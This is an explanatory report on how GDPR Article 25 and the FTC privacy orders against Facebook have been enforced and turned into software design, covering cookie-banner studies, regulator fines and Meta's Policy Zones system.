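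The current signal, Global Privacy Control, works much like Do Not Track but is backed by law. California gives consumers the right to use it to stop companies from selling or sharing their data, and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over it. Compliance is improving slowly but steadily. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes a study in which the signal reduced "intractable" cookies by 30% on average, and refusing the banners on later visits reduced them by a further 32%.

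The contrast between the two signals supports the authority view, because they send websites similar requests and the main difference is that someone can now punish a company for ignoring Global Privacy Control. But Global Privacy Control is also a precise instruction that software can read, so its progress doesn't show that enforcement would work equally well for a duty as open-ended as Article 25.

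Even a precise instruction has to reach the software that does the tracking. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit of an advertising-industry system for passing on Californians' opt-outs, which found that 90% of the advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out. A website can therefore record a refusal correctly while the companies whose trackers it hosts never check for one. On-screen confirmation can also mislead. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) tested American banks' websites and found six that displayed a message saying they had honoured the opt-out signal, although the testing tool detected no support for it.

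### What changed after May 2018

A high violation rate doesn't prove that the GDPR had no effect. Suppose two-thirds of the apps in a sample track people who refuse. If nine-tenths would have done so without the GDPR, the law has protected many users, but if two-thirds would have done so anyway, it has protected none. A 2025 test gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need measurements from before May 2018 and a comparison group that the law did not cover.

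*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Warberg and others of cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking files, on 911 news and media websites in the EU and the United States. Options to refuse became more common after the GDPR took effect, and designs that nudge people towards accepting became less common. The American sites are an imperfect comparison group, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that target people in the EU.

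Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of web pages in a browser to find which consent banner a visitor would have seen. They covered 11,364 websites in 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9% to 30.7%.

The series starts four months after the GDPR began to apply, so it can't measure the effect of the law's arrival. It does show that the legal text had achieved little by then, at least on this point. Many sites had banners that only informed visitors or only let them accept, and accept-only banners became more common until March 2019. Most of the improvement came years later, with large increases in 2022 and 2024. The GDPR's text didn't change over this period, so something else must explain the timing.

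Regulators are the most likely explanation for the rise in 2022. At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because refusing cookies on their sites was harder than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the EU. Many other French sites added a reject button, some by March 2022 and more by September, after Google had announced its redesign. The CNIL had published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and given companies until March 2021 to comply, but no similar rise followed either date. At least in France, companies seem to have waited to comply until a regulator penalised someone.

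Across 23 countries, sites were more likely to have a reject option where the authority had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with published guidance was stronger, at 0.62. This could mean that telling website owners exactly what to build matters more than pursuing cases against them, as the translation view suggests. But the comparison is rough, since Austria and Belgium published their guidance only in 2023, too late to have influenced sites for most of the six years. Privacy may also matter more in general in countries whose authorities publish guidance.

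Individual countries don't fit either explanation neatly. Denmark had the highest rate in 2024, at 61%. It had guidance from 2020 and 15 cases, but no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases or guidance of its own, perhaps because website operators there copied changes made elsewhere. The rate was 14% in Lithuania and Bulgaria, which also had neither.

Many websites get their cookie banner from a specialist supplier, and at least 40% did by 2024. None of the large suppliers made a reject button compulsory, which would have made thousands of sites comply at once. In 2024 a reject option appeared on 55% of banners from the supplier Cookiebot, 13% of those from the free tool Cookies Consent and 27% of those that sites built themselves. Rates rose at about the same time on sites with and without a supplier, so Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners made most of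 the changes. The pressure also fell on owners. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb challenged 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed the faults.

The researchers' method caught only about half of the banners that a person would have found. The missed banners probably affect the measured level of compliance more than the trend, because they were spread over many suppliers and years. Toubiana, one of the authors, works for the CNIL. A reject button is also limited evidence, because the consent rules, not Article 25, require it, and a site can display the button and still track people who press it, as most of the apps in Morel and colleagues' test did.

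### Audits inside organisations

People with access to a company's records can check things that traffic tests can't reveal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited 28 makers of educational software in 2024 and 2025 and published its findings in *Edtech examined* (2026). Schools use these products to take registers, set homework and record concerns about children's safety. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules, including Article 25, when it left the EU.

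Nearly 80% of the edtech companies audited by the ICO could not show how they had built data protection into the design of their products, according to 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology*. Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that almost half had not fully considered data minimisation, and that some classroom apps required schools to provide pupils' ethnicity or health conditions whether or not the app needed them. It also reports that around 70% had set no clear period for keeping data or could not justify the one they had set. Some said they would delete records at the end of the period but instead anonymised them and kept them for their own use.

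Almost 70% of the companies also failed to recognise that they were controllers for some of what they did. They thought of themselves as processors for schools, but they used pupils' data to develop and test new features, and some used the data to train or test AI functions. A company that misjudges its role may never ask what Article 25 requires of it.

The auditors asked companies to demonstrate what they had done, so a careful design with poor records could count as a failure. Almost 90% of the companies did have gaps in the records that the law requires them to keep. These gaps are also some evidence against the view that companies responded to the law mainly with paperwork, since their records should then have been better. The result fits better with companies having paid the law little attention of any kind.

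The companies had volunteered for the audits, and the ICO received no evidence of harm to children. A spokesperson for the industry's trade association told Schools Week that the report had found "substantial evidence of good practice". The ICO made 596 recommendations, and the companies accepted 98% of them and began to act on them. An earlier ICO programme, described in *Education sector* (2020), had given a similar action plan to 11 trusts that run 325 schools. In October 2026 the ICO said that ten AI developers had changed their data practices after its scrutiny (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Regulators can evidently get companies to agree to changes without fining them, but somebody still has to check the software to confirm that the changes were made.

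Data protection officers, who monitor compliance from inside a company, are pessimistic about what such a check would find. *DPO survey* reports that 74% of the officers and other privacy professionals who answered noyb's online survey in November 2023 thought an authority would find "relevant violations" at an average company. But 59% also thought that most companies would "mostly" comply with the GDPR's core rules, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. These views are compatible, since a company may follow most of the rules and still break some.

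The officers' answers about influence fit the authority view. noyb's *Data Protection Day* reports that 56% found it hard to persuade the marketing department to make the changes needed for better compliance. Two-thirds said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. The answer about other organisations matches what happened on French websites after the CNIL penalised Google and Meta.

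These are opinions about a typical company rather than findings about a real one. They also come from a survey by noyb, a group that has filed around 800 enforcement cases and campaigns for more fines. For a later survey of 510 officers in July 2025, noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media accounts, which people who share its views are more likely to follow.

### Visible defaults and internal design

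The clearest improvement since 2018 is in a feature anyone can see, the reject button. A regulator can check for one in seconds, a campaign group can check 500 websites with a program, and an owner can add one without changing the rest of the system. Outside pressure works well on such visible features, but it has not fixed all of them. The banners that Google supplied in 2025 still had purposes already switched on, and the ICO found educational products whose makers had launched new features switched on by default.

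Audit results are worse for features that users can't see. Most of the apps that Morel and colleagues tested let users refuse and stored the refusal correctly, but kept sending the advertising ID. At the educational software companies, the ICO found encouraging work on security, which engineers already understood, but widespread problems with how much data the companies collected and how long they kept it. The interviews with developers suggest the same pattern. No one has measured visible and internal features in the same products over the same years, so the size of the gap is unknown.

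External tests can also miss good design. If a team removed a tracker in 2018 or decided never to ask for a date of birth, the app's traffic doesn't show that decision or whether the law prompted it. In the Spanish audit, 43% of the apps with a usable policy sent none of the personal data the researchers looked for. Some of their developers may have cut back because of the GDPR, and others may never have wanted the data.

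The same tests also miss bad design. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) notes that researchers typically run an app briefly without using it, and do not examine the data it stores. They would miss anything that happens only after a user logs in. Morel and colleagues also did not search for identifiers that an app had scrambled before sending. Outsiders cannot see what happens to the data once they reach the company's servers. In principle, anyone can ask a company what data it holds about them, but noyb found that companies had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*.

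One company the ICO audited had banned its staff from reusing pupils' data and tested new features with invented records. Another company might give its developers copies of real records for testing. A researcher who installed both products and read their network traffic could find no difference between them.

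## What regulators have punished under Article 25

Data protection authorities can demand internal documents that outside testers never see, ask a company to justify a design and order it to change that design. Michelakaki and Barros Vale reviewed how authorities and courts had used these powers under Article 25 up to March 2023, covering 92 cases (82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings). The amounts companies had to pay ranged from about €500, for a Bulgarian courier company that handed a parcel to the wrong person, to a €405 million fine for Instagram's owner, Meta.

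### Where the fines fell

Only four of the decisions are Irish, but they account for about €670 million in fines, close to nine-tenths of the total. Almost all of that comes from two decisions against Meta, the one on Instagram and one that fined it €265 million over Facebook's search tools. Three of the four largest fines elsewhere were Italian and concerned unwanted marketing. The energy company Enel Energia was fined €26.5 million, and the phone companies Wind Tre and Vodafone were fined €16.7 million and €12.3 million.

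Ireland's share has more to do with where companies have their offices than with Article 25. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases, and Meta's main establishment is in Dublin. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026), a law firm's count, traces nine of the ten largest GDPR fines under any article to Ireland and puts all fines since 2018 at about €6.11 billion. Courts can also overturn large fines years later, as a Luxembourg court did in March 2026 when it set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and sent the case back to the regulator.

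The totals overstate the role of Article 25, because most decisions cover several breaches. About €340 million of the Irish total was for Article 25. Greece fined the phone company Cosmote €6 million after a cyberattack, including €1.3 million under Article 25. Cosmote had kept a year of customers' call and location data for statistics, replacing identities with codes. This is pseudonymisation, the only technique named in Article 25, but the Greek authority ruled that it was not enough. Cosmote held the keys to the codes, and the statistics did not require data traceable to customers.

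The GDPR also sets a lower maximum fine for breaches of Article 25 than for breaches of its basic principles. Under Article 83, an authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to design for data protection, the same limit as for failing to keep proper records. For violating a principle such as data minimisation, the limit is €20 million or 4%. The lower limit matters little for the largest companies, since 2% of a €100 billion turnover is €2 billion. But an authority that wants to impose a higher fine has a reason to look for a breach of a principle as well, and Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that authorities often establish both breaches together.

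### When the design itself was the offence

In the Instagram case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected to two features of business accounts, which any user, including children, could switch to. Instagram displayed additional contact details on business profiles, and until 2019 users could not opt out. New business accounts were also public unless the user changed the setting. A stranger could therefore get a child's phone number or email address by viewing the profile.

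Meta had taken some precautions, such as restricting direct messages to minors. The Commission considered that these dealt with problems after they arose, whereas Article 25 required measures to prevent them. It also considered the risk that adults would use the contact details to groom or defraud children enough for a breach, whether or not any had done so. Ten fines made up the €405 million, and the three for breaching Article 25 came to €75 million.

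The Facebook case concerned a tool for finding friends by phone number or email address. Someone could generate millions of phone numbers, enter them and record which profile came up for each. In April 2021 journalists reported that a dataset on 533 million Facebook users was available online. The Commission found that Facebook made users' phone numbers and email addresses searchable by default. Facebook also made numbers searchable when users had given them only for two-factor authentication, and users could not exclude these numbers from the search while still using them for security.

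Meta had limited how many searches a user could make and argued that this was the industry's best practice. The Commission replied with alternatives, such as returning several near matches instead of the exact profile, or detecting automated searches. The whole €265 million fine was for breaching Article 25, with €150 million for the design of the tool and €115 million for the defaults. *Public by design?*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says it was unusual for the Commission to base a fine on this article. In the Instagram decision, Article 25 first comes up in paragraph 156, after the Commission had established other breaches.

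When users of the chat service Discord clicked the "X" on its main window, they stayed connected to the voice room, and others there could still hear them. Discord had designed it that way so that people could talk while using other programs. The French authority found that users would not expect this and that the default broke Article 25. It fined Discord €800,000.

In a smaller Irish case, the Commission applied Article 25 to ordinary programming work. In 2018 the Irish Credit Bureau, which reported on people's creditworthiness, changed its code to make its data more accurate, but a fault in the change corrupted 15,120 loan records over two months. The Commission fined the bureau €90,000 for breaching Article 25 and said that it should have had a documented process for managing changes. Dewitte adds that the bureau had kept no record of its code changes with the results of the tests before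 each release. Programmers use this kind of paperwork to catch faults before they reach customers.

### Acting before anyone is harmed

A design rule should apply before a system does damage, but regulators disagree about how early they can act. Belgium's finance ministry moved a library of tax documents to a site where readers needed a Microsoft account, whose terms included tracking for advertising. The people who complained had refused to log in, so the site had not processed their data in this way. Belgium's data protection authority still found a breach of Article 25, and ruled that the article can apply even when no data is processed and none of the GDPR's principles are violated.

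The phone company Iliad made new customers tick a box that included consent to marketing before it would activate their SIM cards. Iliad was not using the data for marketing and had no plans to, but the Italian authority still found that the sign-up process broke Article 25. It issued only a warning, because nobody had suffered any consequences and Iliad had begun to correct the fault.

The Austrian authority took the opposite approach when a man complained that poor safeguards in a public repository exposed his data to strangers. It declined to act because he could not show that anyone had viewed his data without permission. A Finnish housing company was asking clients for health data it had no right to, but had not yet collected any. The Finnish authority issued a warning that the practice would be unlawful.

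The Finnish authority arguably used the correct preventive tool, because the GDPR provides for warnings when planned processing is likely to break the law. Michelakaki and Barros Vale group its decision with the reluctant ones, but the outcome was the same as in Italy. The Austrian refusal is the clearer contrast, because it left a possibly unsafe system alone until someone could prove misuse. The Belgian authority, by contrast, fined a medical laboratory €20,000 because its website sent patients' results to doctors over an unencrypted connection, although the laboratory knew of no attack and had since fixed the site.

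Even the bolder decisions came after launch. The authorities acted before a particular harm had occurred, but the tax library and Iliad's sign-up form were already in use. The GDPR gives authorities a weaker basis for stopping a bad design before launch. Article 25 binds only controllers, and Dewitte points out that an organisation still designing its system has processed no data, so strictly speaking it is not yet a controller. Once it collects its first data, the duty also applies to its earlier design choices, and an authority can punish it for them.

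### Rejecting a design without naming a better one

In early 2021 the Italian authority restricted TikTok's use of data about children under 13. TikTok asked users for their age and watched their behaviour for signs that they had lied. The authority ruled that neither measure kept children out, and that TikTok had broken Article 25. It ordered the company to introduce suitable barriers, without specifying what those would be, and, until it did so, to stop processing the data of users whose age it could not verify.

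So TikTok's engineers knew that two methods had failed, but not which one would pass. They could have asked for identity documents, but that would have meant collecting sensitive data about everyone to exclude a few. Authorities have also punished companies for demanding identity documents they did not need. In Spain, the recruitment agency Michael Page had to pay €300,000 for asking a woman to prove her identity before it would show her the data it held about her. Age checks were still an unsolved problem in 2023, when the EDPB expressed serious doubts about TikTok's methods. According to Dewitte, the Italian authority argued at the time that children could easily get around a system that relied on the age they gave.

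Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that most authorities were reluctant to say what an appropriate measure would be, or to discuss privacy-enhancing technologies in their decisions. They are reluctant because the law leaves the choice of technique to the controller. A regulator that endorsed a method of checking ages would also share the blame if it failed, and other companies might adopt it where it did not fit. But rejecting a measure without suggesting an alternative gives an engineer little more guidance than Article 25 itself.

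Authorities are more specific about security. The Polish authority told a university how it should have protected stored passwords. It told an online retailer that a username and password were not enough, and recommended a second proof of identity. In both cases it could refer to established good practice, whereas there is no comparable consensus on how to recognise a 12-year-old online.

Designers may learn most from comparing decisions on similar products. During the pandemic, universities used software to watch students taking exams at home. Bocconi University in Milan chose a program whose records included which applications were open on a student's computer, and the data could be kept for more than five years. The Italian authority fined the university €200,000. The IT University of Copenhagen had compared the products on the market and picked the least intrusive. It recorded students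 only during the exam, encrypted the recordings, limited which staff could open them and deleted them after 21 days. The Danish authority approved the design under Article 25 and recommended only a stronger login. A university buying such software could turn those details into requirements and test them.

### What companies had to change

Some authorities ordered changes to the system as well as, or instead of, a fine.

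| Decision | Fault | What the organisation had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo, Italy, 2021 | Staff handling one complaint could see data on all riders and all of a customer's orders | Carry out a set of orders on data minimisation and design within 60 days |
| Public Roads Administration, Norway, 2020 | Toll records stayed in the system for more than ten years, with no automatic deletion | Delete all unnecessary data |
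| City of Rome, 2021 | Parking meters collected number plates, but the city had not told its contractor how long to keep them | Log and monitor use of the system, and set and respect storage periods |
| Roularta, a Belgian media group, 2022 | Consent boxes for partners' cookies came already ticked | Comply with the GDPR within three months |
| Northern Savonia hospital district, Finland, 2022 | Employees' work devices had location tracking switched on by default | Delete the stored location data |

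Some of these orders required deeper changes to the software than others. The hospital could delete a location history in an afternoon. Deliveroo had to reconsider which employees could see which data in its order, message and payment systems. The Norwegian order removed the old toll records, but without an automatic deletion function, records would have built up again.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale report the deadlines but rarely what happened after they expired. The Belgian tax library is an exception. After the authority's inspectors objected to the compulsory Microsoft account, the ministry offered an "anonymous" account. The inspectors tested it, found that it still placed cookies on readers' devices and called the description misleading. Without that test, the authority would have recorded the problem as solved. US privacy orders against Facebook required regular outside assessments,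 so the company's response is easier to follow.

Authorities have continued to rely on Article 25 since the review. In September 2023, Ireland fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default, and gave it three months to comply. PPC Land's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* attributes €240 million of a fine that Meta received in December 2024 to the article. That fine concerned a 2018 data breach. Meta had closed the security hole soon after discovering it, six years before the fine. Together with two earlier Irish decisions, this brings Meta's fines under Article 25 alone to €580 million, more than 9% of all the GDPR fines in CMS's count. Authorities also still issue smaller fines, such as one of €408,000 for a lack of data protection by design, reported in the November 2026 issue of DataAgenda's German newsletter *NewsBox Datenschutz*.

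### Do the fines teach design or security?

Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that Article 25 is "capable of real bite". The decisions they reviewed show that authorities can enforce it, although critics had considered it too vague. Authorities have applied it to search tools, parking meters and exam software, and have given little weight to companies' arguments about cost. Bologna's airport argued that encrypting whistleblowers' reports would be too expensive, but the Italian authority fined it €40,000. Enforcement may not change what engineers build, however, and the review did not examine whether other companies altered their products after these fines.

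The main objection is that many cases began with a leak. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that a large share of the decisions on confidentiality followed a complaint, a news story or a breach that the organisation itself had reported. Much of Poland's record fits this pattern. Its authority acted after strangers obtained data on 137,314 customers of an energy company and 114,963 customers of a mobile operator, and after a probation officer lost an unencrypted memory stick. An engineer who read only these decisions would learn to encrypt, test and patch. Engineers already tend to think of privacy as security, and such fines would reinforce that view.

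The GDPR has a separate article on security, Article 32, so an authority could punish most of these failures without Article 25. Italy's authority did so in May 2026, when it fined Wind Tre €1.7 million and ordered it to comply after security failures affected more than 365,000 customers. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*, lists Article 32 and the basic principles but not Article 25, although the same authority had used Article 25 against Wind Tre's marketing practices in 2020. Belgium's authority cited Article 25 in one case against a politician who misused personal data in an election campaign but not in four similar cases, and a court later overturned the decision that cited it. Counts of Article 25 decisions therefore partly reflect which articles regulators choose to cite for a breach.

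The objection is weaker when the leak led the regulator to a design choice. The Facebook inquiry began with a leaked dataset, but the scrapers had not broken into anything. They used a search tool as Meta had built it, and better encryption would not have stopped them. The decision gave Meta's engineers something to change in the tool itself. Regulators also cannot treat every leak as proof of bad design. The Irish authority said in that case that Article 25 does not impose strict liability, which would make a company responsible for any bad outcome, however careful it had been. Dewitte cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that, under the GDPR's security rules, a leak alone does not show that a company's measures were inappropriate, and the company must have the chance to defend them.

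Many other cases involved no leak. The Berlin authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million in 2019 because its archive could not delete tenants' old financial records. Berlin's data protection commissioner called such archives "data graveyards" and said inspectors often found them. Spain fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition to keep convicted offenders out of its shops, when security guards could have used photographs. In these cases the authorities punished companies for collecting or storing data that a different design would have avoided, as advocates of privacy by design had wanted the law to do.

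Finland's regulator has concentrated on defaults and data minimisation, and Poland's on security and the supervision of contractors, so what engineers learn from enforcement may depend on where they work. This fits the authority view, since companies have reason to fix what their regulator pursues. It also supports the translation view, because regulators are most confident where technical standards already exist.

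New guidelines could make the threat of a fine more consistent. In *EDPB harmonises fining methodology and adopts final DSA-GDPR guidelines* (September 2026), the European Data Protection Board announced that it had adopted guidelines on when authorities should impose fines, which it then opened to public comment. According to DataAgenda's summary of the draft, authorities should presume that any breach that is not minor deserves a fine, and a company could not plead that it had misunderstood the law on a question that EDPB guidelines cover. The board has had guidelines on Article 25 for years, so a company could not easily use the article's vagueness as an excuse. The draft also allows a lower fine for a company that voluntarily repairs a fault before an investigation begins, which would give managers a financial reason to change a risky default before anyone complains about it.

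## Facebook's privacy orders and the code written to meet them

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has been under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2012. The FTC replaced that order with a much stricter one in 2020. Over the following years, Meta spent billions of dollars on privacy and wrote software that restricts what its own programs can do with people's data. Its engineers have described the software in enough detail to trace the regulator's demands most of the way into code, though most of the evidence comes from Meta itself.

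### The orders of 2012 and 2020

The FTC's first complaint alleged that Facebook had let users limit who saw their information and then shared it with outside developers anyway. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. The 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected privacy and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information beyond what their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address the risks of its products, and pay an outside professional to assess the programme regularly. Like Article 25, the order left the company to work out what a reasonable design was.

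In 2018 news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app that collected data about quiz takers and their friends. The FTC opened an investigation that year. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* summarises the complaint that followed. It alleged that many app developers could still get data about their users' friends after Facebook had promised to stop sharing it, and that Facebook was more lenient with rule-breaking developers who brought in significant revenue. It also alleged that Facebook asked for phone numbers to secure accounts without disclosing that it used them for advertising.

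Facebook agreed to a settlement in July 2019, and the new order took effect in April 2020.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | $5 billion |
| Privacy programme | Reasonably designed to address privacy risks | Detailed minimum requirements, to be in place within 180 days |
| New products | No separate review before launch | A documented privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch |
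| Outside assessment | Regular | After six months, then every two years, by an assessor the FTC has approved |
| Executives | No personal certification | The chief executive and compliance officers certify compliance |
| Specific limits on data | No access to a user's data more than 30 days after they delete their account | Also deletion from Facebook's servers within 120 days, and limits on using face recognition and security phone numbers |

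Both orders were to last 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it neither fixed the underlying problems nor deterred Facebook enough.

The 2020 order still left most design choices to the company, but it required someone to consider privacy at a specified point in product development and record the decision. It also addressed one of Waldman's criticisms of FTC assessments by barring the assessor from relying mainly on management's assertions. The rule on phone numbers was more specific. It amounted to purpose limitation for one kind of data, and Facebook had to know which of its systems used those numbers to follow it.

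### The privacy programme and its first assessor

Michel Protti, the Meta executive in charge of the programme, writes in *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025) that the company set up a new organisation to meet the 180-day deadline and has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the number of people working mainly on privacy in the company's product, engineering and operations teams grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023.

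Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) reports an average of 1,200 pre-launch reviews a month, covering products, features and data practices. A year later Protti put the figure at 1,400, or about 65 every working day. A review can range from a quick look at a new button to months of argument about a headset, and Meta doesn't report how many reviews led to a change in the product. Protti doesn't break down the $8 billion either, so it is unclear how much went on engineering and how much on lawyers, training and documentation.

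The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first outside assessment, covering October 2020 to April 2021. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Protiviti found that Facebook had made "meaningful progress" and that the programme's structure was "logical and appropriately comprehensive". But it also found gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work".

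The FTC took a harsher view of the same findings. In May 2023 it published its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, arguing that the number of gaps, and the seriousness of the worst, put the public at substantial risk. The assessor had found gaps in risk assessments, privacy reviews, data deletion and staff training, among other areas. The FTC considered those in the oversight of outside developers particularly significant, because similar problems had led to the 2019 case. It blacked out the details and number of gaps in the public version, so outsiders can't judge whether the assessor found missing forms or uncontrolled data.

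The FTC proposed to tighten the order by barring Meta from launching anything new or modified until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta would also be allowed to use data about people under 18 only to provide the service and keep it secure, and never for advertising or to improve its algorithms. The launch ban would give an outsider the power to stop a release, a power that privacy staff in many companies lack. It could also halt a harmless change to one product because of an unrelated fault in the programme.

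All three sitting commissioners voted for the proposal, but Courthouse News reported that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the coding errors cited by the FTC were closely enough related to the proposed limits on minors' data. A coalition of advocacy groups supported the FTC in a letter published by EPIC, a privacy organisation, and argued that the 2020 order had been ineffective.

Meta objected that the assessment covered only the programme's first six months. It said in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had since worked intensively on the findings and expected the second assessment to show substantial progress. In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC had confused gaps with ineffectiveness. This is a reasonable point about a new programme, since a careful assessor would probably find gaps in any company that large after six months.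 But the early assessment period also means that the most detailed outside evidence about the programme is from 2021.

The FTC's proposal then stalled in a dispute over who could change the order. A federal judge rejected Meta's first challenge in 2023, and an appeals court revived it in May 2025, as reported in MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that only the court had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

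### Promises the code did not keep

The coding errors in the FTC's case show why a company with a privacy policy and many privacy checks can still break its promises. In April 2018 Facebook announced that an app would lose access to a user's non-public data if the user had not opened it for 90 days. Facebook added code to enforce this limit, but in June 2020 an engineer noticed that one route to the data bypassed it. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* quotes a company representative's explanation of the error. Suppose Anna and Ben are friends who have both used a travel app, and only Anna still uses it. The app could request Ben's data through Anna's login, and Facebook's code did not check when Ben had last used the app.

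Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13, had a similar fault. Facebook told parents that children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. But if a child on an Android phone started a group chat by selecting several contacts at once, the app didn't check whether those contacts were approved to chat with each other. Other errors let people add unapproved contacts to ongoing video calls.

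Meta found these faults, fixed them and reported them to the FTC, and pointed out that no company can prevent every bug. The Messenger Kids errors predate the 2020 order, and the travel-app type of error began two years before it, so neither is good evidence about how well the new programme worked. Both happened because programmers had put a check on the route they expected the data to take, but not on another route it could also take.

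In 2021 engineers on Facebook's advertising team described a much larger version of this problem in an internal memo, which the news site Motherboard published the following year. They compared Facebook's data to ink poured into a lake. They wrote that the company could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", even though regulators expected such promises. Facebook replied that the memo left out its extensive processes and controls for complying with privacy rules. The FTC's findings contain similar testimony that it was hard to be sure a feature had never used a given piece of data, because checking meant working through a "long tail" of systems, including rarely used ones.

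A lawyer reviewing a product before launch would have had the same difficulty. She could forbid a team to use security phone numbers for advertising, and the team could agree in good faith, without anyone knowing whether a table the team used contained any of them.

### How Policy Zones works

Meta's main technical answer is Policy Zones, a system that enforces purpose limitation while programs run. Meta's engineers explain that the company had previously relied on "point checks", in which a programmer wrote an "if" statement wherever code used restricted data, or an administrator listed who could open a dataset. When someone copied the data to a new dataset, the restriction did not automatically carry over, so engineers had to audit the code and permissions repeatedly. This became unworkable when a single restriction covered dozens of systems. Mapping where data had travelled helped them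 find the copies, but they still had to check each one.

Policy Zones attaches the restriction to the data instead, using a technique called information flow control. Meta's engineers give the example of a new rule that allows the company to use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread.

An engineer first finds the banana data, with help from software that classifies data automatically, and labels it BANANA_DATA. The label can cover a whole table, a column or a row. Someone also has to record which purposes the labeled data may be used for.

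A user's action triggers a web request that loads data from the banana database. Policy Zones reports a violation because it has no information about what the request is for. The engineer also labels the request, which creates a "zone" around it. From then on, the system checks everywhere the request tries to send data, and it finds that the request writes to two logs without the label, B and C.

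Log B serves a permitted purpose, so the engineer labels it, and the restriction will now apply to anyone who reads it. Banana data aren't needed in Log C, so the engineer removes the code that writes them there. During this work the system is in logging mode, recording violations without blocking them. Once the engineer has dealt with all the violations, she switches the system to enforcement mode. If another programmer later adds a line that sends banana data to an unlabelled log, Policy Zones blocks the transfer.

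Most programs are more complicated because functions call other functions. In Meta's example, a request to prepare breakfast calls a function that makes a smoothie, which calls another that fetches a banana and returns it. The smoothie function now contains banana data even though it never opened the database. The engineer can place the zone around the smoothie function, and the zone then covers every function called from there, directly or indirectly. The rest of the breakfast request can run outside the zone.

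#### Following a label through a database query

Meta stores much of the data in a very large data warehouse, which it uses for analysis and AI training. Engineers working with the warehouse mostly write queries, which read some tables and put the result in a new one. Meta (2025) describes how Policy Zones handles a query that reads records about messages, such as delivery times, and counts the messages each user sent that day.

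A program first works out which tables the query will read and write. Another then compares their labels. If L(x) is the set of labels on table x, and a query combines tables a and b to make table c, the basic rule is

L(c) ⊇ L(a) ∪ L(b)

so c must have every label that a or b has. The table of daily message counts must therefore carry the label MESSAGING_DATA, like the records it came from. If the engineer forgot to add the label, the system may add it automatically or ask what the engineer intended.

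The system also checks the purpose of the query against every label involved. If the banana label permits use in smoothies and fruit baskets, and the apple label permits use in fruit baskets and pies, then a table that combines the two can only be used for fruit baskets. For some rules, it also checks that the query respects each user's consent.

The labels also carry over to AI models trained on the data. When engineers train a spam filter on message records, the training job takes on the records' label and passes it to the finished model. But the engineer who writes the job can override the label the system infers, so the protection also depends on who may override labels and who checks the overrides.

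If followed strictly, the rule would soon label almost everything. A report that used the messaging table only incidentally would inherit its restrictions, as would every later report based on it. Engineers call this label creep. Meta allows exceptions, called reclassifications, when the restricted data do not actually reach the output or when a transformation has made them harmless, such as adding enough statistical noise to hide individuals. Some exceptions need a human expert's approval. The exceptions are necessary, but one that is too broad could cause the system to let restricted data out.

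#### What it took to build

The engineers say that integrating the technology with Meta's main systems took years and needed a larger investment than planned, though they don't say how much money it cost. Implementing one complex restriction could involve hundreds or even thousands of engineers, because each team had to fix its own data and code. The early checks also used too much computing power, and several rounds of redesign made them ten times more efficient.

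The Policy Zones team's first language for writing rules could express complicated policies, but other engineers couldn't understand why the system had blocked them. The team replaced it with simple labels and handled the complications through reclassification. It also built tools that simulate a new label's effect, so engineers can see which programs would break before enforcing it. Marsala (2025) devoted a whole conference talk, *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, to approaches that failed.

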